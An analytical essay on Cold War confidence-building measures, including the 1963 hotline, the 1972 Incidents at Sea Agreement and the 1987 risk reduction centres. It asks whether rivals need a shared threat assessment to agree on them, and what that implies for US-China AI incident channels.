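# Cold War confidence-building measures agreed without a shared view of the threat, and what they suggest for AI

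## What the agreements were, and what the two sides disagreed about

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements that dealt with accidents, misread signals and military encounters that might escalate, but did not limit their weapons. They included a message link between the two capitals, rules for warships that meet at sea, and a pair of offices that exchange formal notices. Each government still saw the other as the main source of danger when it signed. These agreements have drawn new attention because the United States and China, also rivals, have begun to make similar arrangements for artificial intelligence.

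In order of date:

- **June 1963.** Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communications link that carried text, not speech.
- **May 1972.** US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a code of conduct for warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas.
- **September 1987.** The two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which have exchanged notifications since 1988.
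- **November 2024.** At a meeting in Peru, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **September 2026.** Washington and Beijing agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November they were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

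The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the hotline is for heads of government, while the centres are a separate system for the routine notices that other agreements require. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing the 2026 arrangement as a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council describing it as one for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is.

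### What counts as a confidence-building measure

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as a message link, a notification or a rule of conduct, meant to lower the chance of unintended conflict without limiting weapons. (A notification is a message in an agreed format that tells the other side about a planned act or an event, such as a missile test.) More familiar kinds of arms control cap, cut or ban the weapons governments own. The risk-reduction centres, agreed in September 1987, removed no missiles from either arsenal, whereas the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the same two governments signed that December, abolished a whole class of them. The 1972 naval agreement is also a confidence-building measure, since it does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

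The distinction between limiting weapons and building confidence is not perfectly clean, since the INF Treaty did the first but also required the two sides to exchange data and give notice of certain activities. Some writers drop the distinction altogether. Scherbak (1991), in *Confidence-building Measures and International Security*, a study by a Soviet disarmament diplomat, proposed a definition that includes any step towards a favourable climate for arms agreements, and his chart of such measures lists both the INF Treaty and the hotline. He cites the American scholar Joseph Nye for the view that all arms control builds confidence because it reassures adversaries. That may well be true, but such a wide definition is of little use for finding out whether measures that leave weapons alone do any good. The Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998) cites a similar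 complaint from Marie-France Desjardins, who criticised regional security specialists for relabelling too many government initiatives as confidence-building measures. Governments have not settled on a definition either. In 1982, a United Nations panel of experts agreed on the aims of such measures but not on a full definition.

The label also came into common use later than some of the measures it now covers. Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, traces the first use of the term to 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a scheme for mutual aerial surveillance. It became common only in the 1970s, with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed, among other things, to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*,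 calls the Helsinki provisions the first generation and classes the hotline as a "precursor" measure. Analysts therefore developed the theory of confidence-building after diplomats had agreed the hotline in 1963, and applied it to the hotline in retrospect. Such retrospective lists of forerunners call for some caution because they will tend to favour measures that were signed and lasted.

The theory, as Darilek sets it out, is that openness about military activity should reduce the suspicion that secrecy breeds, and that less suspicion should mean fewer of the misjudgements that start wars nobody planned. The meaning of "confidence" is less clear. Scherbak quotes James Macintosh, who described confidence-building as both a procedure (the measures themselves) and a psychological process in which the parties come to see each other differently. A teletype link is plainly a procedure, but calling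 it a confidence-building measure does not show that it changed what anyone in Moscow thought of anyone in Washington.

### Three things that a shared threat assessment can mean

A threat assessment is a government's judgement of who or what is dangerous, why, and how likely harm is. The phrase "shared threat assessment" has at least three meanings, so people who argue over whether rivals need one before they can cooperate are often arguing about different things.

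A shared view of the threat can mean agreement about who is hostile. The members of NATO, the Western alliance, agreed that the Soviet Union was the adversary. Rivals cannot agree in this way, since each names the other, so requiring it would rule out every agreement between enemies. Rivals who regard each other as the threat may still have something to agree on.

A shared view of the threat can mean agreement about what the danger is and how likely it is. In principle, two hostile general staffs could both believe that a false radar warning is the most likely route to nuclear war, and might even put similar odds on it. Washington and Moscow mostly did not reach that kind of agreement. Miller (2020) writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that arms control efforts before the hotline had shown that the two governments perceived the problems and the risks differently.

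Or it can mean only that both sides believe an unintended clash is possible and would be very bad for each of them. This is the minimal shared premise. Both sides can hold it while disagreeing about who would be to blame, which weapon would be involved and how likely a clash is. Two navies can each blame the other for every near-collision and still both want to avoid a collision. Miller finds a belief of this kind even at the height of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when both sides urgently wanted to prevent unwanted nuclear escalation. Kosaka finds it among the Helsinki states, which quarrelled bitterly over human rights but agreed on the need to avoid war.

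The premise assumes little, but not every government shares it. Some think war could come only through the enemy's deliberate decision, and so have little use for a safeguard against accidents. Others regard the supposed danger as a pretext. Something like this happened when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to talk about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which relied on four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two sides disagreed about whether there was a danger to manage at all, which is a deeper disagreement than one about blame.

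Miller argues that the hotline's existence reflects at least an implicit recognition of a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. That may be so, but if the only evidence that the two governments held this belief is that they signed, their signing cannot also show that they needed the belief in order to sign. They might have signed for appearances, or because the agreement required little of them. Showing that the belief mattered requires other evidence, such as what officials said beforehand, what they turned down, and how they behaved afterwards.

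### What Washington and Moscow feared

American officials worried that the Soviet Union might secretly prepare a surprise attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the Soviet state published very little about its forces, so the West had to guess at Soviet capabilities and intentions. From the 1950s onwards, much of what the West proposed was meant to make Soviet forces easier to observe, through aerial surveillance, observers at exercises, advance notice of troop movements, and inspectors on the ground. Soviet exercises added to the worry. In 1981, as Darilek recounts, Soviet forces staged large exercises near the Polish border to intimidate reformers in Poland, and from the outside a big exercise can look much like the start of an invasion.

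The United States feared accidental war as well as surprise attack. Miller writes that after the Cuban missile crisis, deliberate nuclear war seemed unlikely because it would be so devastating, and war seemed more likely to start through accident, misperception or miscalculation. A government wants inspectors and early warning to guard against a planned attack, but a quick way to explain itself if there is an accident. The United States had no single threat assessment that Moscow could have agreed with, even if it had wanted to.

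Soviet fears reflected a different geographic position. The United States kept forces at bases in allied countries close to Soviet territory and sent ships and aircraft on patrol near Soviet coasts, while the Soviet Union had few equivalents near the American mainland. Eastern proposals reflected this imbalance. In 1957 the Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, suggested a zone free of nuclear weapons that would have covered Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states. When NATO began to deploy intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe in 1983, almost every East–West arms negotiation stopped.

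Moscow also feared weapons suited to striking first. Scherbak blames the growing risk of accidental nuclear war on the appearance of offensive systems designed for pre-emptive strikes, and he expected the risk to multiply if the United States deployed any version of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), its 1980s plan for a missile defence based partly in space. The reasoning was that a defence unable to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and so might make such a strike tempting. Scherbak's example of machines causing an unintended clash is also American. He cites the US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, which he attributes to an error by the ship's computers. He shares the American concern about accidents but finds their likely cause largely in American equipment, which illustrates how the two sides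 could hold a minimal shared premise without agreeing about the danger.

The two sides disagreed about remedies for much the same reasons. The West wanted openness that it could verify. According to Scherbak, Soviet officials in the 1960s and 1970s thought openness about military activity was incompatible with national security, and Kosaka adds that for decades they regarded on-site inspection as espionage. They had a point, because the West stood to gain more new information from openness than they did. A foreign attaché in Washington could already learn a good deal from newspapers and published budgets, while his counterpart in Moscow could not. The Soviet Union preferred political and legal commitments, such as a treaty on the non-use of force or a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Western experts called these declaratory, meaning that nobody could verify them and that they would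 not stop an attack.

The two blocs took up the threat itself at a conference in Geneva in 1958, where experts from five NATO countries and five members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, discussed how to prevent surprise attack. The conference failed, which Kosaka attributes to the two sides' divergent views. Five years later, Washington and Moscow had the hotline. They may have succeeded this time because the subject was narrower, or because the Cuban missile crisis had happened in between. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for what to expect from Washington and Beijing.

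The disagreement changed over the 25 years. The 1972 naval agreement was made during détente, the relaxation of tension in the early 1970s. By September 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for two and a half years, and the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection in a European agreement of 1986. In 1991 Scherbak conceded that his side had underestimated the value of openness. He was defending Gorbachev's new policy, so he had a reason to criticize the old one, but the policy did change. The 1987 agreement is therefore a weaker example than the 1963 one of governments agreeing while seeing the danger differently.

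### Three views of the record

One view is that rivals who both hold the minimal shared premise need to agree only on procedure, meaning who sends what message, in what form and how fast. They can still disagree about who the aggressor is and what the real danger is. If so, negotiators should be able to finish a text without settling those disputes, or even discussing them much.

Others hold that two governments must share a fear before they will reach an agreement. They say governments ignore sensible proposals for years, then sign quickly once something frightens them both in the same way. A proposal that failed before a crisis and passed soon after it would support this view, while an agreement reached without a shared fear would count against it.

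Sceptics doubt that the measures matter much in either case. They argue that governments that want to avoid a clash will find a way to talk, and that governments that want to apply pressure can use the new channel to do so. Some add that the measures can do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Darilek reports that critics of the early European measures asked what would happen if the notice of an exercise, or even the invitation to observe it, were cover for a surprise attack.

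## The case that rivals need to agree only on procedure

Around 1960, a few years before the hotline, American strategists developed the argument that enemies can make agreements without settling who is to blame. This was an unusual position at the time. According to Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, most people who cared about disarmament tied it to a change in political relations, believing either that it could only follow a general easing of the conflict or that it would bring one about. Anyone who suggested that the United States had interests in common with the Soviet Union also risked sounding soft on Communism.

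### The interest that enemies share

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a Soviet gain need not be an American loss, because both countries could lose at once. He therefore saw a shared interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, avoiding false alarms and panics that could start an unplanned war, and not letting a third country drag them into war.

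He did not think any of this required trust. Pretending to trust each other might even make it harder for two governments to see clearly what they have in common. Ancient despots, he noted, hated and distrusted one another but still exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

Schelling and Morton Halperin built a general theory on this idea in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Jervis quotes its introduction, which calls "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies the essential feature of arms control. He describes this as the field's fundamental postulate and says it was a stronger claim than it now looks. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest in military policy itself, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest.

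They were thinking in particular of what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose neither side wants war, but whoever fires first would come off much better. A government that thinks war is likely then has a reason to attack, even if it is peaceful, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Its rival sees it preparing and reasons the same way. Both governments can want to escape this trap even if each believes the other created it.

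Conflict and common interest can be parts of one structure. This may seem obvious today, but Schelling (1980), in a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy who admitted he had always thought the two were separable until he read the book.

Schelling also suggested that the two governments could arrange in advance how they would communicate after an accident or a false alarm. The "just procedural" part, he wrote, was making sure that both sides had the same idea of who contacts whom. The intellectual part was working out beforehand how to reassure the other side and what to demand for one's own reassurance. The physical part included keeping inspectors within a few hours' travel of where they might be needed.

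Only the first of these is strictly procedural. To reassure Moscow during a false alarm, American officials would need some idea of what Moscow considers signs of an attack. They would have to understand the Soviet threat assessment, though not share it, and defenders of the procedural view sometimes give this requirement too little attention.

### Agreeing on the text without agreeing on the reasons

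Schelling thought that written agreements require less mutual understanding than unwritten ones. If negotiators write the terms clearly enough, each side knows what it must do without having to accept the other's principles or understand its motives. An unwritten restraint has no terms to consult, so each side has to work out what the other is doing and why.

His example was an American decision to rely more on missile submarines. Washington might mean this as a reassurance, since submarines are likely to survive a surprise attack and so do not need to fire in a hurry. It might also hope that Moscow would do the same. Moscow might miss the point, because a submarine can also get close to a coast and fire without warning. Governments that misread each other therefore have more reason to put things in writing.

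The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized", though he was writing about courts and democracies, not enemies. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly low-level explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1996) opens with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who held that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

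Schelling had already described such a case. In 1960 many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and Washington risked starting a crash programme based on an exaggerated estimate. The United States lacked reliable information about Soviet forces and would have welcomed it. The Soviet Union might also have wanted the Americans to know the truth, because matching an American crash programme would cost money and might make war more likely. Each side could have supported the same exchange of information for its own reasons.

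Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds that people can also agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires. Diplomats often reach agreements of this kind, such as a joint declaration in favour of peace that doesn't commit anyone to answer an urgent message. The procedural view concerns agreement on particular practices, and it gives no reason to expect much from agreement on abstractions.

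However, this idea comes from law, where a court can decide cases that the parties did not foresee. Two rival governments have no court that both would obey, so a gap in the text may bring back the disagreement that the negotiators avoided. This matters less for a message link, which has few terms, than for a long code of conduct.

Without a common view of the threat, limits on weapons are harder to agree on than procedures. Schelling pointed out that judging whether a particular limit is a good idea takes a good deal of strategic analysis. For example, whether a government should welcome missile submarines depends on whether it expects them to be better at retaliation or surprise attack, and its own experts may disagree about that. The analysis also goes out of date quickly. A satellite that seemed useful for warning one year may look like a targeting aid the next. Two governments can agree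 on who sends a message to whom, and in what format, without resolving any of these questions.

### Why some measures enforce themselves

An agreement between two enemies is of limited use if either will break it as soon as it would gain by doing so. In *Coordination and Collaboration*, Stein (1982) offered a way to tell which agreements have this problem.

Two rivals in an arms race may both prefer mutual disarmament to mutual armament, yet each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Arming brings an advantage if the other side disarms, and disarming would be dangerous if the other side arms. Stein calls this a dilemma of common interests (the prisoner's dilemma of game theory). A treaty can help, but each side can still gain by cheating after it signs, so the treaty has to define cheating, make it observable and provide for monitoring. Stein's later book *Why Nations Cooperate*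 (1990) gives the SALT agreements, the US–Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons, as an example.

Common aversion is a situation in which rivals want different things but both want to avoid one particular outcome. Stein gives the example of two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment. Each would like to go first, but both want above all to avoid a collision. A rule that the car on the right goes first solves the problem, even if the drivers disagree about which of them is the worse driver. Once both know the rule, neither gains by breaking it. Stein also says that international arrangements need not rest on any principle, and gives OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, as an example of one that doesn't.

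He uses the term "self-enforcing" narrowly, for arrangements where breaking the terms harms the violator at once, and the harm comes from the breach itself rather than from the other side's retaliation. By that standard, the informal halt in nuclear testing that Schelling described in 1960 was not self-enforcing, because Schelling thought each side held back largely because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

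A message link meets the standard much more easily. A government that cuts the link immediately loses its quickest way of explaining an accident and gains no military advantage. Neither side needs inspectors to check compliance, since a test message will show whether the link works. Miller notes that the hotline has stayed in operation since 1963, through every change in relations between Washington and Moscow. That is what one would expect if the link enforces itself, although a measure that was merely cheap and harmless might have lasted just as long.

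Only the hotline's existence is self-enforcing. A government can keep the line open and still lie over it or leave a message unanswered.

Rules of conduct are also less secure than message links, for a reason Stein gives in a footnote. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each would most like to drive on while the other swerves. Both want to avoid a crash, so they can agree that both will swerve, the second-best result for each. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve does better by driving on. Stein concludes that such an agreement does not enforce itself and that the parties need assurances from each other. Two warships manoeuvring at close quarters are sometimes in this position, which is a reason to expect a naval code of conduct to need more upkeep than a teletype line.

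### How far two governments can disagree and still sign

A simple calculation shows how much disagreement the procedural view can tolerate. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a government signs when

s × p × L > c

where

- p is its own estimate of the chance of an unintended clash in a given year;
- L is the loss it would suffer in a clash;
- s is the share of clashes it expects the measure to prevent; and
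- c is what the measure costs it each year, including any secrets it gives away.

Let L be 1,000 and s be 0.1 for both sides. Side A puts the yearly chance of a clash at 2%, ten times side B's estimate of 0.2%.

| Measure | Side | Expected gain | Cost | Net | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap message link | A | 2 | 0.1 | +1.9 | Yes |
| Cheap message link | B | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Measure that reveals secrets | A | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | Yes |
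| Measure that reveals secrets | B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | No |

Both sides sign the lower-cost measure despite their disagreement. When the cost rises to 0.5, side B refuses and there is no agreement, however keen side A is. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest estimate at which a government will sign, c / (s × L), which is 0.1% for the lower-cost measure and 0.5% for the higher-cost one. The two governments do not need similar estimates as long as both are above the threshold, which is lower for measures that cost less.

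Schelling warned that the methods one side could use to get reliable information about the other's forces might reveal more than the other side could tolerate. This would explain why a closed government might accept a hotline but refuse inspectors, even if it thought both would reduce the risk of war.

Side B may have a different worry, that the measure will embolden its rival. Suppose it expects the rival to take more risks once the link exists, adding 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of a clash. That is an expected loss of 0.3 against a gain of 0.2, so side B will refuse even if the measure costs nothing. A very small change in the rival's behaviour is enough to make the measure a net loss for side B, because side B thought the danger was small to begin with.

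The illustration still assumes that both sides put p above zero and fear the loss, which is the minimal shared premise in another form. A government that puts p at zero will refuse to sign if the cost, c, is positive. It will sign only if some separate benefit, such as looking responsible to allies, makes c negative.

### Where the argument is weakest

Schelling explicitly made one exception to the common interest, for the case where the Soviet Union had already decided to attack. He also admitted that nobody knew whether the Russians were willing to cooperate more than they already did tacitly. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, observed that discussions of arms control "often assumed" that both sides had an interest in stability. These American theories are poor evidence of what anyone in Moscow believed.

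A common aversion to war is also not enough unless each side regards fighting as worse than giving way. In *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein describes a crisis in which neither side wants war, but each would rather fight than back down while the other escalates, so both escalate and end up in a war that neither intended. A procedure for exchanging messages would do little here, since the two sides already understand each other well enough.

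The calculation above also leaves out that governments may care about their position relative to the rival as well as about their own losses. Schelling thought that the more narrowly negotiators define a measure, the more likely it is to favour one side, whereas in a larger package the biases may cancel out. This is an argument against the advice to start with small technical steps. It probably does not apply to a message link, which benefits both governments about equally, but it does apply to exchanges of information between an open society and a closed one.

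Finally, the argument does little to explain the timing. Miller records that a direct link between the two leaderships was proposed, without success, as early as 1958. If the common interest was enough, it is hard to see why the two sides waited until 1963. One answer is that the Cuban missile crisis raised someone's estimate of p above the threshold, but people who think a shared fear has to come first would say that anyone who gives this answer has conceded their point.

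### The same argument applied to AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied similar reasoning to military AI in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They recommended confidence-building measures, some with Cold War precedents, arguing that militaries competing over AI still have an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

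The more recent *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) has some of the same emphasis. It appeared on the Institute for Security and Technology's website just after the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. According to the paper's full title, Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Two governments could follow this recommendation about practice while disagreeing about the main danger from AI.

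Rival governments could not entirely avoid discussing the threat, because a channel for reporting incidents requires some agreement on what counts as an incident. Cold War negotiators could define a missile test fairly easily. It is less clear which AI failures one government should report to another, and the answer depends partly on which failures each considers dangerous.

The Chinese officials who in 2024 dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic were in effect putting the probability of that kind of accident close to zero. If they meant it, better procedure would not have persuaded them to give up much for a channel. Beijing agreed to one in 2026, which could mean that it now thinks such an accident is more likely, that it has other accidents in mind, or that it expects to give up very little for the channel.

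## The case that a shared fear had to come first

People who think a shared fear had to come first accept that Washington and Moscow never agreed on who was to blame for the Cold War, and did not need to. They disagree with the procedural view about where the minimal shared premise comes from. Schelling largely took for granted that rivals with nuclear weapons both feared an unintended clash. The opposing view is that governments come to believe in this danger late, after a bad fright or years of persuasion by experts, and that until then they have no reason to sign anything.

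In the 1950s, a government could expect nuclear war to be dreadful and still plan to win it, or hope to limit the damage with shelters and interceptors.

### How American ideas reached Moscow

The two powers had never fought a nuclear war, so their leaders had no experience to learn from. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation* (*International Organization*), argued that they relied on theories and models instead, which gave considerable influence to the people who supplied them.

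Adler calls these people an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. The American arms-control community included economists like Schelling as well as physicists and mathematicians, many with ties to the military's research laboratories or to RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Adler describes several factions that disagreed on some things but had enough common ground to unite against their rivals.

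Working on a study of American defences convinced one member, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, that no effort the Soviet Union tried to match could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. President Eisenhower had said of such a war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." If Soviet leaders came to think the same, the two governments would share a belief about nuclear war, whatever they thought of each other.

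In Adler's account, American experts worked out a theory of arms control, the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. The two countries wrote these ideas into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles.

Missile defence is a good subject for tracing the spread of an idea, because the theory goes against common sense. The arms controllers thought that defending cities could be dangerous because it weakens a rival's ability to retaliate, whereas most people would assume it is harmless. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, writes that most of the American military leadership found this kind of theory "odd", because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not target Soviet forces or defend its own cities. Soviet generals were unlikely to find it more natural.

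Soviet scientists had several chances to hear the argument from Western colleagues, at the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, at the Dartmouth conferences from 1959, and in a joint study group on disarmament that met for ten years from 1965. In early 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India. That November the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile-defence system. By 1972 Moscow had agreed to limit such systems.

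Soviet policy clearly changed in those eight years, but it is harder to show that American ideas changed it. Adler himself lists other reasons for signing. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were well ahead in the technological race, and they wanted to make their equality with the United States permanent, strengthen détente and free up money for the civilian economy. Those reasons might have been enough without any change of mind about missile defence. Adler can document meetings between experts, but that is not enough to show that the meetings influenced the Soviet leadership's decision.

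The ABM Treaty also differs from a confidence-building measure because it limited weapons. Governments have to agree on much more strategic theory to limit weapons than to install a teletype. Adler does discuss the hotline, but its timing fits poorly with an explanation based on the spread of ideas. The study group and the Udaipur paper both came after the hotline agreement of June 1963. Western scholars also put the main change in Soviet military doctrine later, with Christopher Bluth dating its start to 1964 or 1965 and Michael MccGwire to the end of 1966. RAND analysts wrote in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in the technical approach to arms control. So Moscow signed the hotline agreement before most of the teaching happened, and if a shared belief was necessary in 1963, it probably came from somewhere else.

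### Nye on nuclear learning

*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987), an earlier article in the same journal, gives an account that requires less agreement. Nye examined five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. He found that the amount of learning differed among these areas, and that US–Soviet security had partial regimes (sets of rules and expectations that governments come to follow) but no overall one.

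The case for a shared fear is easier to defend if the fear is only of losing control of a crisis or a weapon. The two governments could have learned that this might happen while still disagreeing about which forces deter an attack, and the hotline depended only on what they had learned about control.

Nye also cites the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who distinguished between correcting a method and rethinking the goals behind it. A government that installs a message link because its messages were slow in the last crisis has corrected a method, but it may not have rethought what nuclear weapons are for.

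Some Soviet officers evidently had not ruled out victory in a nuclear war. In 1965, two years after the hotline agreement, General Talenskii wrote that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve as an instrument of politics. But Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that rejecting the possibility of victory in advance was harmful because it led to "moral disarmament" and fatalism. Rybkin may have been worried mainly about morale, but the exchange, which Nye quotes, suggests that the Soviet military had no settled view for American experts to share. If a common belief made the hotline possible, a few people at the top must have held it, and they signed without waiting for their officers to agree.

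Nye's argument is weakest on whether the shared belief or the agreement came first. He says that learning affects how regimes develop and that regimes also affect learning. If so, an agreement might produce a shared belief as well as depend on one, as people who want to start with procedure hope. Learning is also difficult to observe in a closed government. As evidence, Nye used conversations with academicians in Moscow in 1984 and 1986 and the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who had defected. He acknowledges that other scholars, including Colin Gray, doubted that the Soviets had learned much.

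Adler and Nye should not count as independent sources. Adler thanks Nye and Schelling for their comments, and Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, where he and Nye were colleagues, helped pay for his research.

### The failure at Geneva in 1958

If a shared fear or persuasion had to come before agreement, talks held before either should have failed. The conference on surprise attack, which opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958, is the obvious test case.

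The American side prepared for a technical meeting. In August the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) described its task as analysis to help prepare for "discussions (not negotiations)" between American and Soviet experts. Specialists would study how to detect preparations for an attack and leave the politics to others. Johan Holst, whom Adler quotes, observed that the Westerners often expected to convince the Easterners by logical argument.

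Moscow sent First Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov to lead its delegation. Soviet broadcasts from that month, in transcripts released by the CIA (1958), repeated the position Nikita Khrushchev had set out in a July letter to Eisenhower, that measures against surprise attack had to be combined with certain steps towards disarmament and that it was useless to consider the problem without those steps.

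Each side's agenda reflected its own view of the threat. Inspectors could look for the secret preparations that the West feared, but the Western forces and bases that worried Moscow would be just as threatening under observation. From Moscow's point of view, inspection might even increase the danger, since it could show an attacker where Soviet forces were. The delegates could not agree on what to discuss, because accepting the other side's topic meant accepting its view of the threat.

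The delegates were still arguing about the agenda when the conference adjourned on 18 December with no date to resume. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*, Kuznetsov told reporters that day that the West had turned the talks "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", because it wanted control posts on Soviet soil to collect military information. The worry was reasonable, even though he was speaking for public effect.

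However, East and West had agreed on something else in Geneva a few months before. Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that their experts met from 1 July to 21 August to discuss how to detect violations of a possible ban on nuclear tests, and reached agreed conclusions. No great scare had preceded the talks. The experts had a narrow question about detection, and could answer it without deciding which country was more likely to attack. Their conclusions did not oblige either government to stop testing or admit inspectors, so neither gave up much by agreeing. The agreement is still evidence against any claim that the two blocs were too far apart in 1958 to agree on anything.

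The surprise-attack conference is also an imperfect test because it was about deliberate attack, which delegates can hardly discuss without asking who would launch it. By 1963 the subject, among other things, had changed to unintended clashes, which delegates can discuss without assigning blame.

### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

The other change was the crisis of October 1962. Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, but Khrushchev secretly did so, and an American surveillance plane found them. In *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*, Nye (2012) writes that the 13 days that followed were probably the closest the world has come to a major nuclear war.

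Allison reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022) that Kennedy privately told his brother the risk of nuclear war was between one in three and even. A government that put the risk anywhere near that high would have enough reason to sign almost any measure that required little of it. Both governments had also learned during the crisis how slowly their messages to each other travelled.

Washington and Moscow still disagreed about who was to blame after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington blamed the secret deployment, while Moscow said the missiles were there to defend Cuba from the United States. The crisis is the best Cold War example for people who think rivals need a shared fear, but not a shared account of the enemy, to agree on confidence-building measures.

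The argument would be stronger still with more evidence about what the Soviet leadership concluded. James Dougherty, cited by Adler, noticed some change in the Soviet attitude to arms control after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Back from the Brink*, Weil (2011) focused on Khrushchev and compared learning with other explanations, such as the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics. He concluded that leaders are most likely to reconsider their beliefs after a "formative event" such as the crisis. This fits the argument well, but it is weak evidence because it comes from an undergraduate thesis about one man.

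Americans reacted to the crisis with a sense of triumph as well as fear. Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* recalls that people at the time credited courage and skilful diplomacy with turning back a Soviet challenge. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, spoke the following spring of the crisis's "extraordinary pedagogical importance", and the administration drew lessons about military strategy as well as crisis management. A government that believes it won by standing firm may decide to stand firm again, which is a different lesson from the danger of losing control.

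### Was it the fear or the price?

The failure in 1958 has a simpler explanation. The Western agenda required inspection, which Moscow regarded as espionage, while the hotline required no inspection. The Soviet government might have rejected inspectors and accepted a message link in any year, whether or not the two sides agreed on the threat.

Soviet behaviour after the conference gives this some support. According to Time magazine, the American disarmament negotiator William Foster proposed several measures in the 1960s, including observation posts to reduce the risk of attack by surprise or accident. The Communist side still said that Western inspection teams would be "NATO spies". Moscow accepted on-site inspection only in 1986, so the fright of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had not made intrusive measures acceptable.

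But cost cannot easily explain why a proposal for a direct link between the leaders, which Miller dates to 1958, also failed. The link would have been cheap and would have required no inspectors.

| Type of measure | Before the Cuban crisis | After the Cuban crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap: a direct message link | Proposed in 1958, no agreement | Agreed in June 1963 |
| Intrusive: inspection on Soviet soil | No agreement at Geneva in 1958 | Moscow accepted it only in 1986 |

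The hotline proposal failed before the scare and succeeded after it, which suggests that fear mattered. Moscow accepted the hotline soon after the scare but held out against the intrusive measure for more than 20 years, which suggests that intrusiveness mattered too. Agreement on the hotline probably depended on both the fear and how little the hotline intruded on Moscow.

That is a lot to conclude from so few cases. The 1958 link may have failed because nobody powerful pushed for it. Other things had changed by 1963, including the American president and Moscow's relations with China. The Soviet position at Geneva doesn't clearly fit either explanation. Moscow was open to some measures against surprise attack but wanted them combined with disarmament. It may have sincerely believed that the weapons were the danger, or it may have wanted disarmament in return for allowing Western inspection.

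### What this would mean for AI

Washington and Beijing have not jointly acknowledged any AI accident as a danger to both. If a shared fear has to come first, we would expect their talks to resemble the 1958 Geneva talks more than the hotline negotiations. Their 2024 meeting in Switzerland did, because the two sides wanted to discuss different problems.

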